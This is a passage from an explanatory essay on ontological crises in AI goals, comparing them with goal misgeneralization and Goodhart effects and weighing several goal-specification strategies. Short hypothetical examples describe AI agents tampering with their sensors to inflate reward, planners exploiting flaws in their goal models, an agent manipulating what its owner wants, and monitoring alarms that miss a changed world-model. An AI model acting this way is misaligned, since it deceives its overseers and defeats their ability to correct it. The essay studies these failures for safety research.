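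The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which developers give an AI an imperfect version of what they want. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that an AI can suffer from both. If the owner weighed the tray, and everything heavy in the house lay by the front door, the robot might end up going to the door because of a measure that was wrong to begin with.

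An ontological crisis can also lead to a Goodhart effect. Suppose the robot has the particle model and the nearest-match rule, so it accepts bottle caps as coins. If it searches only the living room, it brings back three coins and a stray cap, and the owner hardly notices. If it searches the whole house, it finds the drawer full of caps and brings back a tray of them. The crisis made the definition slightly wrong, and the wider search made the resulting error much larger. Confining the robot to the living room would mostly hide the problem, but a correct translation would remove it.

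### Questions for telling them apart

| Failure | Did the agent's model change? | Was the goal well defined beforehand? | Does more optimisation make it worse? | Would more training data have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal misgeneralization | Not necessarily | Yes, for the designer, but training fitted other goals too | It makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal | Usually, if the data separated the two goals |
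| Goodhart effect | Not necessarily | The measure was, but it only stood in for the goal | Often | Only if the data improved the measure |
| Distribution shift | At most its probabilities | Yes | Not usually | Usually, if the data included the new conditions |
| Ontological crisis | Yes, in its terms | Yes, in the old model | Only if the translated goal is wrong | Not unless the data applied the goal to the new terms |

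Goodhart effects are often, but not always, harmful. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is what the designer wants and ξ is the error. They model optimisation by keeping only the outcomes where M is above a threshold m, then raising m.

Suppose G and ξ are independent and both follow a bell curve, with variances of 4 and 1. At high thresholds the average value of G is then about 4/(4 + 1) × m, or 0.8m, so raising the threshold still produces more of what the designer wants. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign, even though M becomes less and less useful for ranking the outcomes that remain. In another of their examples, huge errors are much more common than huge values of G, and tend to occur when G is small. With one choice of settings, the average value of G falls in proportion to 1/m², so doubling the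 threshold cuts it to a quarter. Fluff in the robot's tray is a harmless error, as in the first example, while gravel is a harmful one.

The categories also overlap. Demski and Garrabrant describe *extremal Goodhart*, in which optimisation pushes an agent out of the range where the measure used to work, so this Goodhart effect causes a distribution shift. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. While the agent was unskilled, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Then it became good enough to cut down nearly all the trees, and doing so left the landscape bare. It took a long time to learn to leave some standing.

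The last question in the table most clearly separates the crisis from the CoinRun failure. The guarantee that Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved covers any mix of mazes the designer can generate, but it doesn't cover a new theory of matter. Training could have prepared the robot for the particle model only if somebody had already labeled arrangements of particles as coins.

### Armstrong's case for a single problem

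In a short LessWrong post in January 2016, Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier rated the severities of ontological crises, suggested that they might be the same problem as bad behaviour outside a familiar environment. In both cases, an AI has learned to respond to certain regularities that then disappear, either because the AI discovers that things are not what it thought or because its environment is different. Both could be seen as imperfect extrapolation from partial training data.

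Armstrong developed this in 2020 into the idea of *model splintering*, which Armstrong and colleagues describe as a change in conditions that makes once-valid concepts invalid. Suppose an AI learns to sort red cubes from blue eggs. Counting red things and counting cubes give the same total in training. When red eggs turn up, the totals differ, and the AI can't tell from its training which one the trainer wanted.

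Armstrong seems to be right that many of these failures have the same structure: several features used to go together, and the goal doesn't specify which of them matters. The coin used to be at the right end of the level, and the two definitions of temperature used to agree. In de Blanc's corridor, counting from the left and from the right gave matching results until there was a fifth place.

On this view, an AI should watch for cases where its goal has several natural extensions that disagree, and then become cautious or ask for help. Armstrong adds that it should compare each new model with the one it had in training, not just with the most recent one. Suppose the AI at first notices only colour, and after training it keeps counting red things in a world that contains red eggs. When it later starts to notice shape, nothing seems ambiguous, because its rule is already "red". Only a comparison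 with the training set, where everything red was also a cube, would show that the trainer might have meant cubes.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this approach on CoinRun in 2023. Their agent looked at 50 of the new levels, without receiving any rewards, and produced two guesses about its goal. One matched getting the coin and the other matched reaching the right end. An agent that pursued the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of levels. When a person chose between two pictures, each showing success under one of the guesses, the figure rose to 71.70%. The program that only moved right had got the coin in 55.50% of levels, so a single answer from a person helped a lot, although the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The method is proprietary, which makes it hard for others to examine.

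A commenter on the splintering idea thought it had less to do with unfamiliar environments than Armstrong believed. A program trained on black cats and white dogs may sort by colour and then get white cats wrong. Its features haven't changed, only the pictures people show it. A change of model, by contrast, is something a learning system does to itself. Armstrong asked why this difference mattered, and the commenter answered that the two problems call for different prevention, even if the remedies afterwards, such as switching the agent off, are much the same.

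The coin agents support the commenter. In CoinRun the wrong goal was already there when training ended, and moving the coin would have exposed it. Testing the household robot in more houses would not have revealed what it would do with the particle model. The two failures also need different monitoring. An alarm for unusual camera images would go off in a dark house but not when the robot received the particle model, because the images would look the same as before. An alarm for new terms in the robot's model would catch the particles but miss the moved coin. Some agents could also adopt a new physics without setting off that second alarm. Armstrong notes that AIXI would move from classical to quantum physics by giving more weight to different programs, as it does with all evidence, so nothing in its calculation would mark the change as special.

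Armstrong also separates cases where people can see that the AI has made a mistake from cases where their own wishes aren't definite enough to decide. The person who chose between the two CoinRun pictures already knew that the coin was the goal of the game. If the diamond machine showed its programmer two pictures, one of ordinary diamond and one of diamond made from carbon-14, the programmer might not have an answer.

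## What the problem implies for giving an AI its goals

If the programmer of the diamond machine has no answer about carbon-14, the machine will still do something, and what it does depends on the form its goal takes. Designers have at least seven options for that form. The cases of the coins, the corridor, warmth, souls and "now" are useful tests because no option passes all five.

### Goals about the agent's inputs

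Suppose the coin robot's tray has a sensor that clicks whenever a coin drops in, and the robot's utility is the number of clicks. If the prankster replaces the robot's model with particle physics, the utility function still works, because any model that predicts the robot's inputs also predicts the clicks. Similarly, an agent that has to keep a thermometer reading at 27 °C does not need to translate warmth into E/k.

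In the corridor, the programmer could tell the agent to be two moves to the right of wherever it last received the signal for the left end. This instruction picks out old 3 in a corridor of four places and new 3 in a corridor of five. It is unambiguous only because the programmer had to specify which end to count from, a detail they could leave out when they wrote "the third place".

Because no sensor detects souls, the designers might count recorded conversions instead, and the agent would then pursue conversions whatever it came to believe about souls. To decide who exists "now", the AI could count everyone whose messages had reached it, which is close to the rule that people matter once the AI could have seen their birth. This settles who counts, but for a reason unrelated to what the programmer meant.

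The main drawback, as de Blanc warned, is that an agent may tamper with its sensors. The robot might get three clicks an hour from coins but 3,600 from tapping the sensor once a second. The other agent could tape a small heater to the thermometer and let the room freeze.

It may also be impossible to change such an agent's goal later so that it concerns the world rather than the agent's inputs. Arbital points out that one of the programs AIXI uses to predict its inputs might simulate a whole universe, find an advanced civilisation in it, and give that civilisation a reason to forecast the images from AIXI's camera. The program might contain information about the amount of real diamond in the world, but no known general rule could extract it.

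### Predicting with the new model and scoring with the old one

The robot could keep its household model just for scoring, much as Wei Dai thought people do. It would use particle physics to predict what its camera would show after each plan, use its original software to pick out the household objects in those predicted images, and score them with its original utility function. The images connect the two models, so nobody has to specify which particles make up a coin.

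This works for coins that the camera would see. It also works for warmth if the old model contains things like ponds and thermometers. If the old model instead consists of classical atoms and the formula E/k, the agent will still cool a warm room. In the corridor, the old model gives zero probability to the signal "neither" after three steps to the right, so from then on it provides no probabilities for the agent's location and no score.

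If an agent's goal is to save souls and it still scores outcomes with its old model, it counts every devout death as a soul saved. It therefore preaches as though souls certainly existed, even while it plans its sermons using a model without souls. If the goal depends on "now", a Newtonian scoring model needs a single date for every birth in the distant galaxy. Someone has to write the rule that converts relativistic events into Newtonian dates, which means making a choice the programmer never made.

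Letting a powerful model plan against a simple model of the goal is also dangerous. *mesatranslation and metatranslation* distinguishes engineering failures, which are random, from adversarial ones, in which something searches for weak points. A capable planner searches in this way, and it can easily defeat a shallow model of the goal. Suppose the robot's recognition software mistakes one scene in a million for a room full of coins. If the robot compares 100 plans, it has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding such a scene. If it compares ten million, it will find about ten, and it will choose one of them because they score highest.

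### Translating the goal before switching the agent on

De Blanc suggested translating the goal to a family of models in advance. A goal defined for a corridor of four places would need 96 translations to cover every corridor from five to 100 places. Each translation starts from the original goal, so the result doesn't depend on which models the agent adopts before its final one.

The programmer can also read the results, see that the map has moved the third place to new 4, and rewrite the goal if that's wrong. The crisis still happens, but it happens when someone is there to resolve it.

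How well this handles coins and warmth depends on what the programmer includes in the family. A programmer who includes quantum solids will probably notice that E/k stops matching the thermometer. McCluskey's programmer, who thinks in Newtonian terms, wouldn't have thought to include relativity. The method also cannot signal that a term refers to nothing. The probabilities in each column of φ add up to 1, so every new state is treated as a mixture of old ones. A world without souls will therefore get its value from the old states that behave most like it.

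Checking every model soon becomes impossible as the family grows. A family of models that differ in 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion members, so the programmer could inspect only a tiny sample. And if the true model is outside the family, the agent has the same problem as the diamond machine that could represent the world only as classical atoms.

Arbital considers restricting the language in which models are written instead of listing the allowed models. Its example is dynamic Bayesian networks, diagrams that show what causes what from one moment to the next. These should be able to represent any program with limited memory, so the restriction needn't rule out the true model. A utility function could search such a network for "the cause of this picture of a diamond", which it can't do with an arbitrary program. This could still fail, because the simplest network that fits the evidence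 might itself be simulating some other program, and the diamonds would then be as hard to find as before.

### Learning the goal from people

An agent can treat its goal as something to find out. Suppose the coin robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want money or small metal discs. The owner finds a bottle cap in the tray and throws it away. The probability of the owner doing this is 0.95 if they want money and 0.05 if they want discs, so the robot is now 95% sure that the owner wants money. If the owner throws away a second cap, the robot becomes 99.7% sure.

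People also show a lot about what they value in warmth when they turn up radiators and cover seedlings. The corridor is harder, because people who have only used a corridor of four places have done nothing that distinguishes new 3 from new 4. An agent that learns from everything people do might discover why they wanted souls saved, and could then fall back on those reasons. But nobody has ever had to choose between two definitions of "now" in another galaxy, and in McCluskey's story the only person whose opinion counts is dead.

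This approach replaces the problem of finding coins in a new model with the problem of finding people and what they want. Arbital suggests identifying the programmers as the agents that caused the AI's code to exist. That definition might survive a change in the AI's model of physics better than one in terms of carbon atoms. Diamonds could likewise be defined as whatever caused a set of labelled pictures.

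However, the page warns of a strange way this could go wrong, called "Christiano's hack" after the researcher Paul Christiano. An advanced AI might believe that superintelligences elsewhere are running simulations of it. If there were 999 simulated copies with exactly the same inputs as the real AI, it would think it 99.9% likely that a computer had produced its pictures. "Whatever caused these pictures" would then mean something inside the computer, and the superintelligences would in effect have chosen the AI's goal.

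The agent may also try to change what people want, or what their words mean, like the successor that could make its builder want graphite. To guard against this, Arbital proposes making the agent treat the boundaries of its goal's terms as a historical fact. If "coin" means what the owner meant by it when giving the order, the robot gains nothing by later persuading the owner that buttons are coins. But the owner may not have had a view about every case at the time.

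### Stopping to ask

When an agent finds several things that its goal might refer to, it could pursue a weighted mixture of them. Arbital thinks it would be better to ask the programmers, especially if the candidates call for different plans. In the corridor, let p be the agent's probability that the programmer meant new 3 rather than new 4, and let c be the cost of asking. Standing in the likelier place is worth p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, and asking first is worth 1 − c. The agent should therefore ask if

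c < 1 − max(p, 1 − p)

If the two places are equally likely, asking is worthwhile as long as the penalty for asking is below 0.5. But if the agent is 95% sure, a penalty of 0.1 is enough to stop it from asking, and it will be wrong one time in 20. That error rate may be acceptable in a corridor, but not if choosing one of the candidates would be disastrous.

This calculation starts only after the agent has noticed the ambiguity, and in most of the cases it might not notice. An error from the coin counter clearly signals a problem, but a count of 0 coins or 0 saved souls looks like any other number. A reading from E/k also looks ordinary, and the AI's own clock will always supply a "now".

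One remedy is to give the agent several definitions that agree in the old model and tell it to stop when they disagree, as in Armstrong's proposal about the red cubes. An agent that defined temperature both as E/k and as a thermometer reading would have noticed that the two disagreed. But the designer has to think of the second definition beforehand. Detecting a term that probably refers to nothing, such as "soul", requires a different check.

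The agent must also be able to find someone to ask. If its design defines the programmers as whoever appears on a particular webcam, the agent can no longer identify them when the webcam breaks. A definition that allows for new webcams has to identify the programmers within the agent's model, where the original problem can recur. If nobody answers, stopping quietly is safe only if the designers have made it the preferred response.

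### Short, bounded tasks

A designer can also accept that the robot's goal will sometimes be wrong and limit what the robot can do to pursue it. The order might be to search the living room for an hour and bring back at most ten coins. If the robot follows the nearest-match rule, the owner loses an hour and gets a tray with a few bottle caps in it. The designer could also limit the temperature agent to running one greenhouse until morning, which would put one tray of seedlings at risk.

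According to Arbital, the problem is more likely to be avoided in practice with a *genie*, an AI that carries out orders, than with an agent that pursues one goal indefinitely. If the programmers know the genie's algorithms and the genie doesn't rewrite them, its way of representing the world may not change suddenly. The programmers may even be able to read through the changes and repair the goal's definitions as they go.

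In the case of souls, the designers could tell the agent to organise a church service for Sunday, which it could do without having any view about souls. The designers would still be confused about souls, though, and would have to keep deciding what to order. The strategy fails completely for the colonists, because even a signal takes 2.5 million years to reach them, so no task that helps them can be short.

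An AI is less useful if it is given only small tasks and a person has to check each one. Suppose it can finish 1,000 tasks a day and a person can check 50. The owner can limit the AI to 5% of its capacity or leave 95% of its work unchecked. A long series of small tasks can also add up to a large project with a badly defined goal, and checking each task separately wouldn't reveal that.

### Restating a goal in ordinary language

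The last option is to store the goal as a description and work out again what it refers to whenever the model changes. Arbital gives a formal version. To find carbon in a diamond, a program might search each new model for things made of six particles of one kind, near six of a second kind and six of a third, which share particles of the first kind with four similar things arranged in a tetrahedron. It can do this whatever label the model uses for carbon.

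An instruction such as "collect the loose change" leaves much more to the agent's understanding. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo (2026) recalls that instructing an AI in plain language once made little sense to machine-learning researchers, who expected to set goals through reward functions. Language models have made such instructions normal, but Ngo suspects that most researchers would still give a confused answer if asked why the models follow them.

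The coin case is easy because an agent that understands the sentence knows that bottle caps aren't change. Warmth is easy too, because "keep the room warm", like Demski's preferences over events, doesn't mention particles. In the corridor, "stand in the third place" is as ambiguous as before, though an agent that understands language may realise this and ask. "Send souls to heaven" still refers to nothing, so the agent has to decide whether to do nothing, look for a substitute or work out why anyone gave the order. "People who exist now" can be read in any of McCluskey's six ways.

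Each restatement of the goal can also introduce an error. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* considers a future language model that asks itself how its goals would apply if it ran the world. That is a much larger change of setting than people normally imagine when they think about their values, and the model might extend its goals badly. The method also requires the AI to have concepts that match human words. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes what would happen if the AI lacked them. It would be unable to follow instructions reliably, and if it cared about keeping "humans" around, it might replace them with something easier to maintain that fitted its own idea of a human.

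### A game-playing system that rewrites its goal

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes a small working system that restates a goal when the system's list of objects changes. The system plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games without instructions. The player sees only pixels and rewards and has to discover the rules and the aim. Later levels can add new objects and conditions for winning.

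The system keeps two descriptions of each game. One is a set of notes in ordinary language, including guesses about the goal and unresolved questions. The other is a Python program that turns the pixels into a list of objects and predicts the result of each action and the reward. When a prediction fails, a language model revises the program and may change the list of objects as well as the rules. After a reward or a change in its notes about the goal, the system turns those notes into yes-or-no conditions on the current objects. It keeps a condition only if the condition agrees with every reward recorded so far, and then searches for actions that will satisfy it.

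In one game, the notes suggested the aim was to fill three cups. The system filled all three at once and got no reward, so it recorded that filling the cups was not the winning condition and kept looking for it.

This is close to an experiment Arbital had proposed, in which an agent learns its own model of an environment, a program finds the objects of the goal in that model, and the agent keeps pursuing them when new information changes the model. It is also a fair small example of rebuilding a goal from notes in ordinary language. However, OPINE-World has no initial goal to preserve. It has to find one, and the game's rewards correct its guesses. After the prank, the coin robot has to translate the goal it was given, and it has no feedback in the house to show whether the translation is right.

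The main test scored the system's efficiency by comparing its number of actions with that of human players. The full system scored 78.4%, while the same language model without the system scored 1.5%. The full system cleared 160 of 183 levels and finished 20 of the 25 games. Without the part that directs it to poorly understood objects, it scored 58.2% and cleared 126 levels.

Courtis and colleagues also tested prediction and repair in one game. The full system's programs predicted 83.9% of 100,000 unseen moves exactly, compared with 66.9% when the system couldn't keep notes in ordinary language. It cleared the first three levels in an average of 217 actions with the notes and 438 without them. When the researchers changed how the doors moved, the system repaired its program by changing about five lines, while a version that had to put all its rules in a single function changed 314.

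None of these tests measured whether a restated goal matched what the designer meant. In these games the reward defines success, so a condition that predicts the reward is good enough. Courtis and colleagues note that a goal that agrees with past observations may not agree in states the system hasn't visited. In CoinRun's original levels, the system's check would have accepted either "reach the wall" or "reach the coin".

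### The strategies compared

| Strategy | Coins | Corridor (third place) | Warmth | Souls | "Now" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal about inputs | Works until the robot taps the sensor | Works, because the goal has to name an end | Works until the agent heats the thermometer | Pursues a stand-in, such as conversions | Counts people once news of them arrives |
| New predictions, old scores | Works for coins the camera would see | Fails after the third step | Works with an everyday model but not with E/k | Preaches for ever | Needs a rule for dating distant births |
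| Translation in advance | Works if the family includes suitable particle models | Works if the programmer checks the result | Works if the family includes quantum solids | Assigns a value even if nothing matches | Fails if nobody thought of relativity |
| Learning from people | Works for ordinary coins | Needs examples from the longer corridor | Works | May recover the original motive | Has no examples to learn from |
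| Stopping to ask | Works if the counter raises an error | Works | Needs a second definition to compare | Needs an alarm for terms that refer to nothing | Has nobody to ask |
| Short tasks | Limits the loss to an hour | Limits the error to one short stay | Limits the loss to one night | Leaves the question to the designers | Cannot reach the colonists |
| Ordinary language | Works | Works only if someone says which end | Works | Has to guess at a motive or a substitute | Leaves all six readings open |

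Designers can combine these. The owner could tell the coin robot in plain words to collect loose change for an hour, and have it show them anything doubtful before it starts on the kitchen drawer. The time limit reduces the harm from a wrong interpretation, and seeing the doubtful items lets the owner correct some mistakes in advance. The same combination would work for the greenhouse and the corridor. It would help much less with souls and "now", because the designers' own ideas are mistaken there and they may not know the answer when asked.

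### How much the problem should guide strategy

One commenter on Arbital's page suspected that the problem came from toy examples. The commenter thought a hand-written definition of diamond in a hand-written model was an obvious dead end for real systems, and nearly as obvious a dead end for making diamonds. The serious proposals the commenter knew of defined behaviour in terms of what the AI perceives, so they had no list of objects to go out of date. A follow-up comment six months later repeated the objection and said that Bostrom had reached it independently, and that people at MIRI, when pressed, defended the problem with a subtler, unpublished argument. The commenter accepted that getting an AI to care about the real world at all is a real problem, but found this a strange way to describe it.

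Armstrong's argument that ontological crises are part of a larger generalisation problem is another reason to give them less separate attention. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong puts new places and new laws of physics on one continuum. If that's right, a method that extends an AI's values sensibly to new places and technologies might also extend them to new laws of physics, and researchers could work on it without waiting for a crisis. But Ngo thinks the term "goal misgeneralization" is misleading because "correct generalization isn't a well-defined concept". Treating an ontological crisis as a case of generalisation would then leave open which translation of the AI's values is right.

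Others, by contrast, expect any system that outgrows its designers' concepts to run into the problem. In *Ontological Breakthroughs and Individuation of Phenomena in the Natural and Human Sciences*, McAllister (2026) describes a characteristic form of progress in the natural sciences, in which scientists replace a theory with one that posits radically different things. An AI that did original science would presumably make such replacements too. *Constituting What Counts* argues that the difficulty already applies to language models. It says that people and AI systems each build their own picture of what exists, that these pictures don't automatically match, and that designers should build a meeting point between them instead of hoping the model learns the right list of things.

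John Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) goes furthest in basing a research agenda on the problem. Wentworth plans to search an AI's internal concepts for something suitable and make that the target of the AI's planning. He thinks most other workable plans also depend on knowing which concepts different minds will share. His main result so far, a theorem with Lorell about concepts that are stable across models, helps identify what information such concepts carry, but not how a mind represents that information or what laws connect one concept with another.

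One reader replied that this may work for gases but not for values. Concepts such as love and humour, and probably consciousness, may depend on how human minds are built, in which case an AI would have no particular reason to form them. The reader also doubted that simply copying the concepts into an AI with a different kind of mind would extend people's values correctly to new situations.

The five cases suggest that the sceptics are partly right. The coin counter and the formula E/k fail because somebody wrote them by hand, and an agent that had learned about money and warmth from people would probably not make either mistake. With souls and "now", however, better learning would only make the AI copy a confused idea more accurately. An AI could learn those goals perfectly from the people who hold them, and the goals would still refer to nothing, or to several things at once, when the AI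 learned more than its teachers knew.

The importance of the problem depends a good deal on what the AI is for. A household robot seldom needs a concept that its owner lacks, so short tasks with a few questions should be enough. That advice doesn't help someone who wants an AI to look after people for millions of years. Even Arbital presents the problem partly as one more reason not to write a utility function by hand, which the commenter already accepted. They still disagree about whether an AI that learns its goals will have learned how to apply them to things its teachers never imagined.
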